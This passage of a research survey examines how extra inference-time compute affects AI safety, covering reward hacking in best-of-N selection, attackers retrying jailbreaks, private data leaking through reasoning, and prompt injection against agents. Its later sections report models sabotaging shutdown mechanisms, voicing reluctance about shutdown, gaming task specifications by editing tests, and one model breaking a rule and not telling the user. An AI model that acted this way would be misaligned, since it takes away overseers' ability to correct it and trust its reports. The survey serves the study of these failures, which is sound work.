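Beam search did about as well as best-of-N in *STAIR* but much worse in *Saffron-1*. The two studies count compute differently. *STAIR* counts only the reasoning steps that the model generates and leaves out the verifier's compute. Its beam search also calls the verifier once per candidate step instead of once per candidate token, so it would need far fewer calls for the same amount of text. The results may therefore differ more because of how compute is counted and how large each step is than because of which search finds safer answers.

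This kind of verifier protects a model only when the operator controls how the model is run. Anyone who can download an open model's weights can run it without the verifier, a limitation that *Saffron-1* acknowledges.

### When the highest score goes to a mistake

Choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses that the scorer overrates as well as good ones. The top score among a few samples usually belongs to a good response, but among thousands it may belong to a rare response that the scorer badly overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

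Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that selecting too hard for an imperfect score can eventually make the true quality worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found an extreme case in programming, where the verifier was a set of tests that some faulty programs could pass. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of samples for Llama 3.1 8B was three or fewer, even when the compute used for sampling was not counted.

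Later work has looked for ways to avoid this problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that it occurs in best-of-N sampling when N is large, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies whether a better selection rule could keep improving results as compute grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), standard best-of-N sampling got better and then worse as N increased, while a variant with more pessimistic scoring improved throughout.

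The problem can arise in safety systems even when the filter is very accurate. Wachi and colleagues simulated their two-score system, which filters responses for safety and then ranks them for quality. In the simulation, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. Quality scores cluster tightly around 0.8 for the safe responses, but average only 0.2 and vary five times as much for the unsafe ones.

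The system returns an unsafe response about 2% of the time with one sample and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. With 8,192 samples, roughly 80 unsafe responses and 3,200 safe ones pass the filter. The highest-scoring unsafe response typically scores about 2.6, while the safe ones rarely score much above 1.5. If the system picked at random from the responses that passed, it would still return an unsafe one about 2% of the time.

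The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, for each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the responses, and a separate HarmBench classifier judged the returned responses. When the Beaver reward model did the ranking, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

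The responses, filter and judge were the same for both reward models, so the choice of reward model alone changed the direction of the result. At N = 256, the system had no safe response to choose from in 1.6% of cases with either model. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, a safe response was available but an unsafe one ranked higher. The first kind of failure becomes rarer as N grows, because the samples are more likely to include a safe response. The second can become more or less common, depending on how the reward model scores unsafe responses that pass the filter.

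The researchers also tried a method that limits how strongly the system can favour high scores. It held down the increase with Beaver. Skywork's scores were good, so limiting their influence made the results worse, with 8.7% of responses unsafe compared with 6.8% under ordinary selection.

A system can avoid the conflict between quality and safety by ranking responses by the safety score itself. According to Iyengar's analysis, the outcome for large N then depends on how often the very highest-scoring responses are safe, rather than how often passing responses are. The system can do much better than the 9.5% in the yes/no example if the verifier's most confident judgements are nearly always right, but much worse if an attack produces unsafe responses with unusually high safety scores.

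*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports a favourable result at small N. Its system chose among ten responses using a score that penalises unsafe content, and gave safe responses more than 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with an older method. The two systems differ in training as well as sampling, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of sampling alone. The paper also warns that errors in the scoring models may stop a larger N from helping.

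### When the attacker draws the samples

An attacker who can keep trying also benefits from more samples, but keeps the most harmful response instead of the safest. If tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that a single try succeeds. An attack that works on 2% of single tries therefore has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries.

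This figure assumes that every prompt is equally vulnerable. The average would also be 2% if half of the prompts failed on 4% of tries and the other half never failed, but an attacker with 50 tries per prompt would then succeed on only 43.5% of prompts. If 2 prompts in 100 always failed and the rest never did, retrying would not help the attacker at all. More samples don't help a defender on prompts that always fail, or an attacker on prompts that never fail.

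*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) works out the general case. If P is the probability that a response to a given prompt is safe, the attacker fails k times in a row with probability E[P^k], the average of P^k over prompts. If P comes arbitrarily close to 1 on some prompts, this average falls slowly, as a power of k, because attacks on the safest prompts keep failing over very many attempts. If every prompt has at least some fixed chance of an unsafe response, the average falls exponentially.

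Both patterns appeared in the tests. Without an attack, most prompts to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, had a P close to 1. Under one automated attack, the highest P was about 0.9, so an attacker with 50 tries would fail at most 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.5%. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slower pattern even under attack. If a good defence leaves some prompts with almost no chance of a successful attack, it may therefore matter more against a persistent attacker than its effect on a single try suggests.

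Judging errors also build up over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses will report at least one successful attack in 50 tries about 40% of the time, even if every response is safe.

In many services, an attacker makes k tries and the operator draws N responses to each one. If the verifier is perfect and each response independently has a 0.5 probability of being unsafe, a try succeeds only when all N responses are unsafe, which has probability 0.5^N. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most k × 0.5^N, so the operator can offset a doubling of k by drawing one more response per try.

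With the imperfect verifier from the yes/no example, the operator has no such option. If the system refuses when no sample passes, an attacker with ten tries succeeds 40% of the time when N = 1 and 61% of the time when N = 4. Drawing more samples makes that system easier to break, so the operator needs a better verifier or a limit on the number of tries to defend against an attacker who keeps trying.

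## Whether the answer, the reasoning or an action is judged

Besides choosing how to add compute, researchers have to decide whether to score the final answer, the chain of thought or actions such as tool calls. The same run can pass by one of these measures and fail by another.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tests Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, as the assistant on a hospital's patient portal. The system prompt contains invented records for three people and a rule against passing one person's data to another. In one example, a logged-in patient gives a wrong social security number for someone else and asks the model to correct it. With reasoning on, the model writes the true number in its chain of thought, concludes that it must politely refuse, and does so. It passes if only its answer is judged, but fails if its reasoning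 is judged too. If the model had also been able to send emails and had emailed the record to the patient before refusing, only a check of its actions would have caught the email.

### Opposite trends from the same models

Wu and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made most final answers safer or left them unchanged. They also scored the reasoning text on the same three tasks, failing any chain that contained malicious material, whatever the final answer was. These scores fell as the budget grew, which they call an inverse scaling law. For R1-Qwen-14B, the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000, and resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60 points. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points across the models.

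A month earlier, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, reported the same split for personal data. They gave models an invented user's profile and asked whether to share one field, such as the user's age, in a situation such as booking a restaurant. When they used budget forcing to raise the reasoning budget of three open models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.85 points on average, while that of the reasoning fell by 12.35. Both scores come from the same runs, so the trends can only differ because of which text was scored.

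Part of the improvement in the answers came from general caution. Two of the three models also became less likely to share fields that the situation called for, by 7.8 and 3.5 points.

### The chance of at least one bad token

Wu and colleagues explain the inverse trend with a short argument. Suppose that some tokens are malicious, for instance because they spell out a secret. Let E(L) be the event that at least one of the first L reasoning tokens is malicious. A chain with a bad token among its first 100 also has one among its first 101, so the probability of E(L) cannot fall as L grows. If every token also carries a risk of at least p, whatever came before it, the chance that all L tokens are clean is at most (1 − p)^L. Therefore:

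P(E(L)) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, the bound is about 1% at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000.

The first step holds for budget forcing, where a longer run is a shorter run with more tokens added at the end, but it does not carry over to effort settings. At high effort, a model may write a chain that differs from the first word onward, and a long chain that starts by restating the confidentiality rule could be less likely to contain the secret than a short one that starts by looking up the secret. The step also applies only to the reasoning. A model can still correct something bad in its reasoning and give a safe answer, so answers could get safer as chains get longer even if the argument is right.

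The constant minimum risk is an assumption. A language model gives almost every token some positive probability, but that probability can be negligible. At one in a billion per token, the total risk over 16,000 tokens is about 0.0016%. The risk per token may also fall along the chain, for example after a decision to refuse. If it starts at 0.0001 and halves every 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one bad token is still about 1% at 100 tokens, but only 13% at 16,000, and it hardly rises after that.

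The results from Green and colleagues fit a risk per token that falls as reasoning continues better than a constant one. When their three models chose their own reasoning length, which averaged 350 tokens, about 54% of the chains contained private data. A constant risk per token that produces 54% at 350 tokens would produce 32% at 175 and 90% at 1,050, a rise of 58 points. The measured rise was about 12 points. The comparison is rough because the 54% comes from the full benchmark and the measured rise from a sample of it. Green and colleagues attribute most of the leakage to simple recollection, such as when a model asked about the user's age writes the age down. That can happen in the first few sentences, after which more reasoning adds little risk. Some prompts may also nearly always cause a leak while others almost never do, which would likewise make leakage rise less with length.

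### Quoting an instruction in order to reject it

The injection score has another problem. Wu and colleagues took their prompts from a dataset introduced in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). Each planted instruction in the dataset has a "witness", a string that should appear in the output if the model followed the instruction. For example, the witness for the planted question about what books are made of is "paper".

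Searching for the witness works well for final answers, since an explanation of an accounting law has little reason to mention paper. It works less well for reasoning. A model might write that the passage also contains a question about what books are made of, that the answer would be paper, and that it should ignore the question because it comes from the data. This is what the developer wanted, but the search finds "paper" in the chain and records a failure. A longer chain leaves more room for such deliberation, so part of the fall from 90% to below 20% may come from the model considering the planted question and rejecting it.

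This is the largest of the three declines that Wu and colleagues report for R1-Qwen-14B, but they say it matters less in practice, because someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the output and gains nothing from a mention in the reasoning.

Other researchers have tried finer scoring rules. Otroshi Shahreza's automatic check does not count a diagnosis that the user had already named in the question. Audits by two language models did count such mentions and reported more leaks in the reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each sentence of a chain as harmful, safety-preserving or neutral, so one harmful sentence followed by a refusal can be distinguished from a complete set of instructions. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), the judge reads only the reasoning but is instructed to predict whether the final response would be harmful and not to classify the reasoning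 itself.

These rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same reasoning chain. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that collects reasoning and answers separately, Qwen3-8B outlines ways to get around a drug test and then refuses the request. A judge assessing the reasoning itself should mark the chain as unsafe, while a judge who uses it to correctly predict the answer should mark it as safe.

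### Who can read the reasoning

A reasoning chain that contains a secret or harmful instructions does harm wherever someone can read it. An attacker who reads a passcode in the reasoning has it even if the model does not repeat it in the answer, and the same is true of usable instructions for a crime. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, and some commercial services have displayed it too.

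Hiding the reasoning chain reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues cite a red-teaming competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Leaks can also happen by accident. In one example from Green and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 refuses to give the user's age, then starts reasoning again inside the answer and states the age.

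Some systems also keep old reasoning in the conversation history, where the model can use it later. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing the protected record after the first turn, which left it only in the earlier reasoning, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations.

His tests, from November 2026, show that the problem persists in newer open models. In all four model families with a reasoning mode, between 3% and 49% of complete replies leaked protected data only in the reasoning. For Qwen3 8B, switching reasoning on cut leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in the answer, the reasoning or both. For Apertus 8B, it raised leaks in the answer from 69% to 79%, and 87% of replies leaked in at least one of the two places. Gemma 4 31B exposed records in only 3% of replies, so reasoning over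 confidential data does not have to lead to heavy leakage. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. These tests compare reasoning on with reasoning off, so they do not show how leakage changes with the length of the reasoning.

Even the final answer can leak private information that a text search would miss. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, the model refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. It answered "no" for most of the other people without a diagnosis, so a refusal strongly suggested that the person had one.

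### Actions that have already happened

A model that considers a planted instruction and rejects it has done no harm. If it sends the email first and rejects the instruction afterwards, the email has still gone. The accumulation argument is therefore at its strongest for actions, since later reasoning cannot undo them. (Some tool calls, such as a search, may do little damage anyway.)

Wu and colleagues simulated tool use during reasoning. Their open models had no built-in ability to do this, so the prompt told them they could write calls inside the reasoning chain. The prompt also contained planted instructions to call a particular function. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all of these instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 87% with a budget of 8,000. As the researchers acknowledge, this is weak evidence about real agents. The result may also overstate the trend, because a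 model that has to stop after 100 tokens has little room to write any call.

For an agent with real tools, risk may depend more on the number of tool calls than on the number of tokens. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 ordinary tasks at several reasoning budgets. From the low to the high budget, GPT-5.4's output grew 2.3-fold, but its tool calls rose only from 12.5 to 18.1 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output grew 2.6-fold, and its calls rose from 5.9 to 11.6. Suppose each GPT-5.4 call carries an independent 0.5% risk of doing something harmful. The risk per task then rises from 6.1% at the low budget to 8.7% at the high one. If the risk grew with tokens instead, it would rise from 6.1% to 13.5%.

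More reasoning does not always lead to more actions. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), higher effort increased the number of turns on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, but barely changed it on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Raising effort could therefore add opportunities for harm in some kinds of work but not in others.

Refusals in text are a poor guide to what an agent does. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looked for runs in which a model refused a harmful request in text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted such a call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in text, or 79.3%. Some of these may have been exploratory calls made before the model decided to refuse, but they were still forbidden. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a gap between refusal and action for up to 66% of the requests that a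 model had refused in chat, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same gap in open models.

Attackers can deliberately make an agent act harmfully while its final response looks harmless. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a competition in which participants tried to do this, so that someone who read only the final response would see no sign of the harmful action. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

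None of these studies shows whether longer reasoning makes harmful actions more likely. The closest evidence on models with real tool use comes from system cards, the safety reports Anthropic publishes with its models. These compare prompt injection attacks with thinking on and off. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that thinking made the model more vulnerable on one tool-use benchmark. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded in 21.7% of cases with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic's other prompt injection tests of that model did not show the same pattern.

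The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for three models in three environments. The table gives the share of injection attempts that succeeded with no additional safeguards around the model, first with thinking and then without it.

| Environment | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% / 0.41% | 7.03% / 17.44% | 0.31% / 0.29% |
| Computer use | 0.54% / 0.39% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 2.25% / 6.04% |
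| Browser | 3.70% / 4.30% | 31.5% / 17.8% | 0.93% / 1.01% |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the success rate by more than half in coding and raised it by about three quarters in the browser. Both differences are spread over many scenarios, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the other differences are tiny. The gap for Opus 5 in computer use comes from about 15 successes versus 11 in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario. These results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes agents safer or less safe, and comparing thinking on with thinking off cannot show what happens as reasoning gets longer.

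Results for newer models are harder to interpret in this way. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that a classifier in its injection tests can route a request to Opus 4.8 as a fallback. These tests therefore measure the whole system, like tests of a model with a safety verifier.

The card for Opus 5 also describes a case from internal use in which the final answer alone would not have revealed a rule violation. A near-final version of the model fetched a web page with a command-line tool, although its instructions forbade this. Anthropic found that the model had mentioned the rule in its reasoning, argued at some length that it did not apply, and then did not tell the user about the violation.

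## Misbehaviour without an attacker

No attacker told the near-final version of Claude Opus 5 to fetch that web page. The model reasoned at some length about a rule it had and argued itself out of following it. In the attack tests where more reasoning helped, it mostly did so by giving the model more chances to recognise a violation and apply a rule. Without an attacker, there is no planted instruction to spot and often no stated rule, so the effect of more reasoning depends on what the model tends to do and what opportunities it finds.

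Suppose a company limits each hotel booking to $200, and its assistant has to book a two-night stay that costs $240. After a short chain of thought, the assistant might report that it cannot make the booking. After a longer one, it might realise that splitting the stay into two $120 bookings would get around the limit. After an even longer one, it might decide that this defeats the purpose of the limit and ask a manager. More reasoning makes the workaround easier to find and also easier to reject, so it could make the assistant behave worse or better.

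### Three ways to make a model overthink

In July 2025, Gema and colleagues published a set of tasks on which reasoning models got worse as they reasoned longer. They tested nine models and compared three setups.

In the controlled setup, the prompt gave the model a token budget and a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told it to use all its thinking tokens. OpenAI's models got a low, medium or high setting instead of a numeric budget. For a comparison without reasoning, the researchers turned thinking off in the Claude models and inserted an empty reasoning section in the open ones.

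In the natural setup, the prompt did not mention a budget. The researchers ran each question five times and ranked the runs by length. They then compared the shortest runs across all questions with the second shortest, and so on up to the longest. This controls for question difficulty, but not for chance differences early in a run.

The cautioned setup used the same range of budgets as the controlled one, 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, but the model was told it did not have to use the whole budget.

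Every model reasoned for longer when larger budgets were requested, but the correlation was modest and the relationship was not linear. A flat result across budgets is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning length had no effect.

### An apple, an orange and some distractors

The simplest task was to count two things, so the correct answer was always two. In one example, the prompt began with the statement that you have an apple and an orange. Between one and five irrelevant statements about probabilities followed, and the prompt ended with the question of how many fruits you have.

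Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning got longer, both with larger requested budgets and in naturally longer runs. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in the shortest natural runs to 30% in the longest, but Gema and colleagues found no such drop when they raised the requested budget. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect across budgets.

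For R1, then, length was a good sign that a run had gone wrong, but there is little evidence that asking for more reasoning would have made it go wrong. The transcripts suggest that runs could become long because they were going badly, as models typically got caught up in the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. The result for Opus 4 is stronger evidence against longer reasoning because the researchers set the budgets themselves. The decline in the Claude models also persisted in the cautioned setup, so the instruction to use every token cannot fully explain it.

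On logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate when they reasoned longer without being asked to, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became more accurate when the researchers requested more reasoning. For o3-mini, the gain depended on the wording of the prompt, and in the cautioned setup it was less accurate when it reasoned more.

These tasks measure accuracy, but one also shows how longer reasoning can shift a model's judgement. In that task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, and Opus 4 relied on them fairly heavily when it used no reasoning. As its reasoning got longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. The shift largely disappeared when the prompt included a few students with their real grades.

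The irrelevant statements that substantially reduced accuracy looked like part of a mathematics or programming problem. Accuracy barely changed when the added statements concerned philosophy, cognitive biases or the behaviour of AI models, even though one of them was a claim that 90% of models agreed with the user that there were four items. The largest drop with these statements was about 2 percentage points.

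### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the nine models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits that could make an advanced AI dangerous, such as seeking power or resisting correction. One set had 953 questions about shutdown. In a typical question, the user says a better assistant is ready and the model will be unplugged, and the model has to choose whether or not it is okay with that.

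As reasoning got longer in the controlled setup, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. Sonnet 4's 13-point decline is too large to be due to chance. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be a little over 2 points for a single pass through the questions, and the researchers made three passes.

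It is also the result they chose to highlight, because it showed the clearest trend. Results for most other combinations of model and trait were flat or noisy. A few models gave less desirable answers to questions about accepting correction when they reasoned than when they didn't, but reasoning for longer made little further difference. The study found one clear decline in one model and smaller changes in both directions elsewhere, which does not support a general claim that longer reasoning brings out dangerous traits.

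The prompt may have contributed to that decline. A two-option question about feelings needs little reasoning, so a model that must use 16,384 tokens has to write more than the question requires. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged some preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms, such as whether a failing system should stay in use. With 16,384 tokens, its language became more emotional and introspective, and it often discussed whether the preference was real or simulated. The experiment cannot show whether this is a stable preference that short answers hide or a mood produced by the writing itself.

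A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence about behaviour. A model might say it is okay with being unplugged and still disable a shutdown script to finish a task, or it might express reluctance and then do nothing. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises 2025 trials in which Palisade Research tested what models did. In more than 100,000 runs across 13 models, several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. The sabotage rate reached 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

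*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model decide whether a better-performing candidate should replace the deployed model. It decides twice, once as the deployed model and once as the candidate. The benchmark scores are the same both times, so a model that changes its recommendation with its role is favouring itself. Running this test at several effort levels would show whether longer reasoning increases the bias, without asking the model about its feelings or staging a shutdown.

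### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that accepts shutdown in 47% of its answers might always accept it on the same 47% of questions, or it might practically toss a coin on every question. These would be very different problems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed a way to separate them. (Four of the five researchers had also worked on the 2025 study, so the two are not independent.)

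They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average response is from the right one. Variance is how much its responses differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

In a simple version, a safe response scores 0, an unsafe one scores 1, and the right response is always the safe one. If a model is unsafe with probability p on some question, then bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. Suppose two models are each run many times on 100 questions. Model A is unsafe in every run on 20 questions and never on the rest, while Model B is unsafe in 20% of runs on every question. Both are unsafe 20% of the time, but A's error-incoherence is 0% and B's is 80%.

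Hägele and colleagues used this to compare three kinds of scaling. Their main measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to each answer instead of a 0 or 1, but they found the same patterns with other versions.

The first analysis used natural variation in length, splitting at least 30 responses to each question at that question's median length. On the GPQA science questions, the longer half was much more incoherent than the shorter half. The same was true on the SWE-bench software tasks when runs were split by number of actions. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, so the longer runs failed less predictably but not much more often. Since nobody assigned the lengths, this cannot show that length caused the inconsistency.

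Requesting more reasoning had a small effect in the other direction. On GPQA, larger reasoning budgets improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting themselves, but they could not check this because the companies do not publish how their budgets work.

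Their third method was parallel. They drew 320 responses from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the answer probabilities over groups of E responses. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as statistical theory predicts, and bias did not change. Applied to the two invented models, with the error totalled over the 100 questions, this gives:

| Responses averaged (E) | Error of model A | Error of model B | Error-incoherence of model B |
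|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 80% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 50% |
| 32 | 20 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 11% |

Averaging the responses removes most of model B's error but none of model A's. A model that consistently pursues a wrong aim is like model A, because every response reflects that aim and so does their average. Using a safety verifier to choose among the responses would not help either if none of them is safe.

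Averaging is also hard to apply to actions. A model can answer a science question several times and combine the answers, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot go back and try again from the same starting point. Some actions also have no sensible average. If half of a car's plans are to swerve left around a pedestrian and half are to swerve right, the average is to drive straight at the pedestrian. An agent could draw several plans and vote before each step, but errors from earlier steps would still carry forward. Hägele and colleagues saw errors build up like this in small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure. The networks' error-incoherence rose with each step.

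This evidence is too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The budget and averaging results come from science questions with known answers, where, as the researchers acknowledge, the training objective was probably not badly wrong. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the damage appears as bias, which the researchers worry would dominate as models become more capable. Error-incoherence also measures only the share of error that is incoherent, so a model with 90% incoherent errors may still do most of its serious harm through the other 10%, if those errors all push in the same direction.

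They did study safety questions, including the same shutdown set, but only in relation to natural reasoning length. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning. When they removed the answer options, the models' free responses also varied more on those questions. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about disconnection in nearly every run. This fits the coin-toss reading of its 47% better than the idea of a settled wish to survive, but it is only one example.

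### Collisions while the model is thinking

Agents can do harm without any particular motive. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) puts eight recent models in charge of an agent walking through a simulated city. At each step, the model gets a camera image and chooses to move, turn or wait. Pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while it decides. The simulator automatically counts collisions, separating those that happen while the model is thinking from those that happen while the agent carries out an action.

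The researchers ran each model on 36 crowded routes at three effort settings. The lowest was called "low" for every model, but the names of the other two varied by company. The table gives average collisions per route at lower, middle and higher effort.

| Model | All collisions | Collisions while acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 / 29.8 / 51.8 | 3.3 / 8.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 / 28.2 / 31.5 | 7.5 / 3.6 / 2.5 |
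| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 / 18.9 / 64.9 | 6.0 / 5.4 / 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 / 20.9 / 46.6 | 24.3 / 8.9 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 / 33.0 / 81.2 | 2.7 / 5.5 / 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.2 / 71.0 / 80.5 | 4.5 / 7.6 / 5.6 |
| Inkling | 29.8 / 36.6 / 49.4 | 12.4 / 2.4 / 5.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 / 78.4 / 90.1 | 9.7 / 5.8 / 2.2 |

From lower to middle effort, collisions fell for three models and rose for five. From each provider's default to the highest setting, they rose for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average increased from 40.7 to 62.0.

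Delay accounts for all of that average increase. Collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1 per route, while collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9. In an extreme case, Claude Fable 5.1 took 5.8 seconds per decision at its default setting and 51.9 seconds at the highest. This raised its total deciding time from roughly 5 minutes per route to 45, and people kept walking into it during that time.

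Collisions during actions are a better guide to the quality of the decisions. From lower to higher effort, they fell from 24.3 to 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 but rose from 3.3 to 17.0 for GPT-6 Astra. Delay still affects this measure, because a model that thinks for longer acts on an older image. Xu and colleagues removed this delay in a separate test by freezing the city while the model was thinking. Collisions fell from 40.7 to 3.3 per route, but the test covered only default effort. Their results therefore cannot show whether more effort leads to safer decisions when the environment doesn't change while the model thinks, as is the case for most software agents.

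Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated eight routes with different random traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 21.9 collisions with a standard deviation of 2.2 between repetitions, while DeepSeek averaged 55.1 with a standard deviation of 19.3.

### An impostor that waited too long

Higher effort can also change an agent's strategy in a way that looks safer than it is. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recreates a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly impostors, who try to kill the others without witnesses and lie about it in meetings. The other six complete tasks and try to vote the impostors out.

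In a side experiment reported in August 2026, the researchers raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort as the impostor and left everything else the same. Its wins fell from 14 of 24 matches (58%) to 5 of 24 (21%). Only two of those five wins involved any kills. The other three came from reaching the game's step limit, which counts as a win for the impostors.

The model won far less often at high effort, but its win rate is a poor measure of dangerous deception. Its plans show that it kept postponing its attacks until nobody was watching, which gave the other players time to finish their tasks. It had become more careful about getting caught, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it had become more honest. The researchers did not report how often it lied at each setting. If the other players had had less time, the same patience might have helped it win.

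Ahn and colleagues call the result exploratory because it comes from one model and a small number of matches. The game's rules also require the impostor to deceive, so the test measures how the model deceives, not whether it would do so unprompted.

### Gaming the task and telling the truth

Newer models still misbehave without an attacker. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which frontier models working as agents sabotaged code or assisted with fraud. The evidence on how often models misbehave at different levels of effort differs by type of misbehaviour.

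More reasoning effort seems to make specification gaming somewhat worse. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, for example by editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared low and high effort in six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All six gamed their tasks more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them, so the evidence for each of those three is weak. If effort made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. The models faced the same tasks, so the results are not fully independent and the true chance is higher.

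The two Claude models in the study gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. They gamed less with a little reasoning and more again with a lot. Comparing reasoning on with reasoning off could therefore suggest that reasoning reduces gaming, while comparing low with high would suggest that it increases gaming. One possible explanation is that some exploits are the obvious thing to try and a short chain of reasoning is enough to reject them, while others take a long chain to find. The travel assistant's two one-night bookings would be an example of the second kind.

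Other studies of agents fit the idea that more effort creates more opportunities for misbehaviour. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) had agents improve methods for training AI systems. From the lowest to the highest effort setting, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm, rather than just adjusting its settings, rose from 8% to 64%. In the part of the study that covered the lowest setting, the median number of evaluations an agent ran also rose from 4 to 16. These agents were doing legitimate work, and their boldness contrasts with the impostor's hesitation, but an agent that tries more things and makes deeper changes is also more likely to come across an exploit. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between agents' measured scores and their real performance widened as they were given more steps. Agents often take more steps at higher reasoning effort, but the two are not the same.

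Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect on honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models more likely to choose honesty over deception, and that they became more honest the longer they reasoned. This need not conflict with the gaming results, because a model choosing whether to lie already has both options, whereas an agent usually has to discover an exploit before it can use it. The reasoning text often predicted the final decision poorly, so the gain in honesty does not seem to come simply from the model persuading itself. The paper's explanation is that honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's space of possible answers than deceptive ones, so a model that moves around in that space for longer is more likely to end up at an honest one.

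It is less clear whether newer models share Claude Sonnet 4's drift on shutdown questions. That model dates from May 2025, and it was the only one of the nine models in the original study with a consistent decline.

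## Comparing the methods at equal cost

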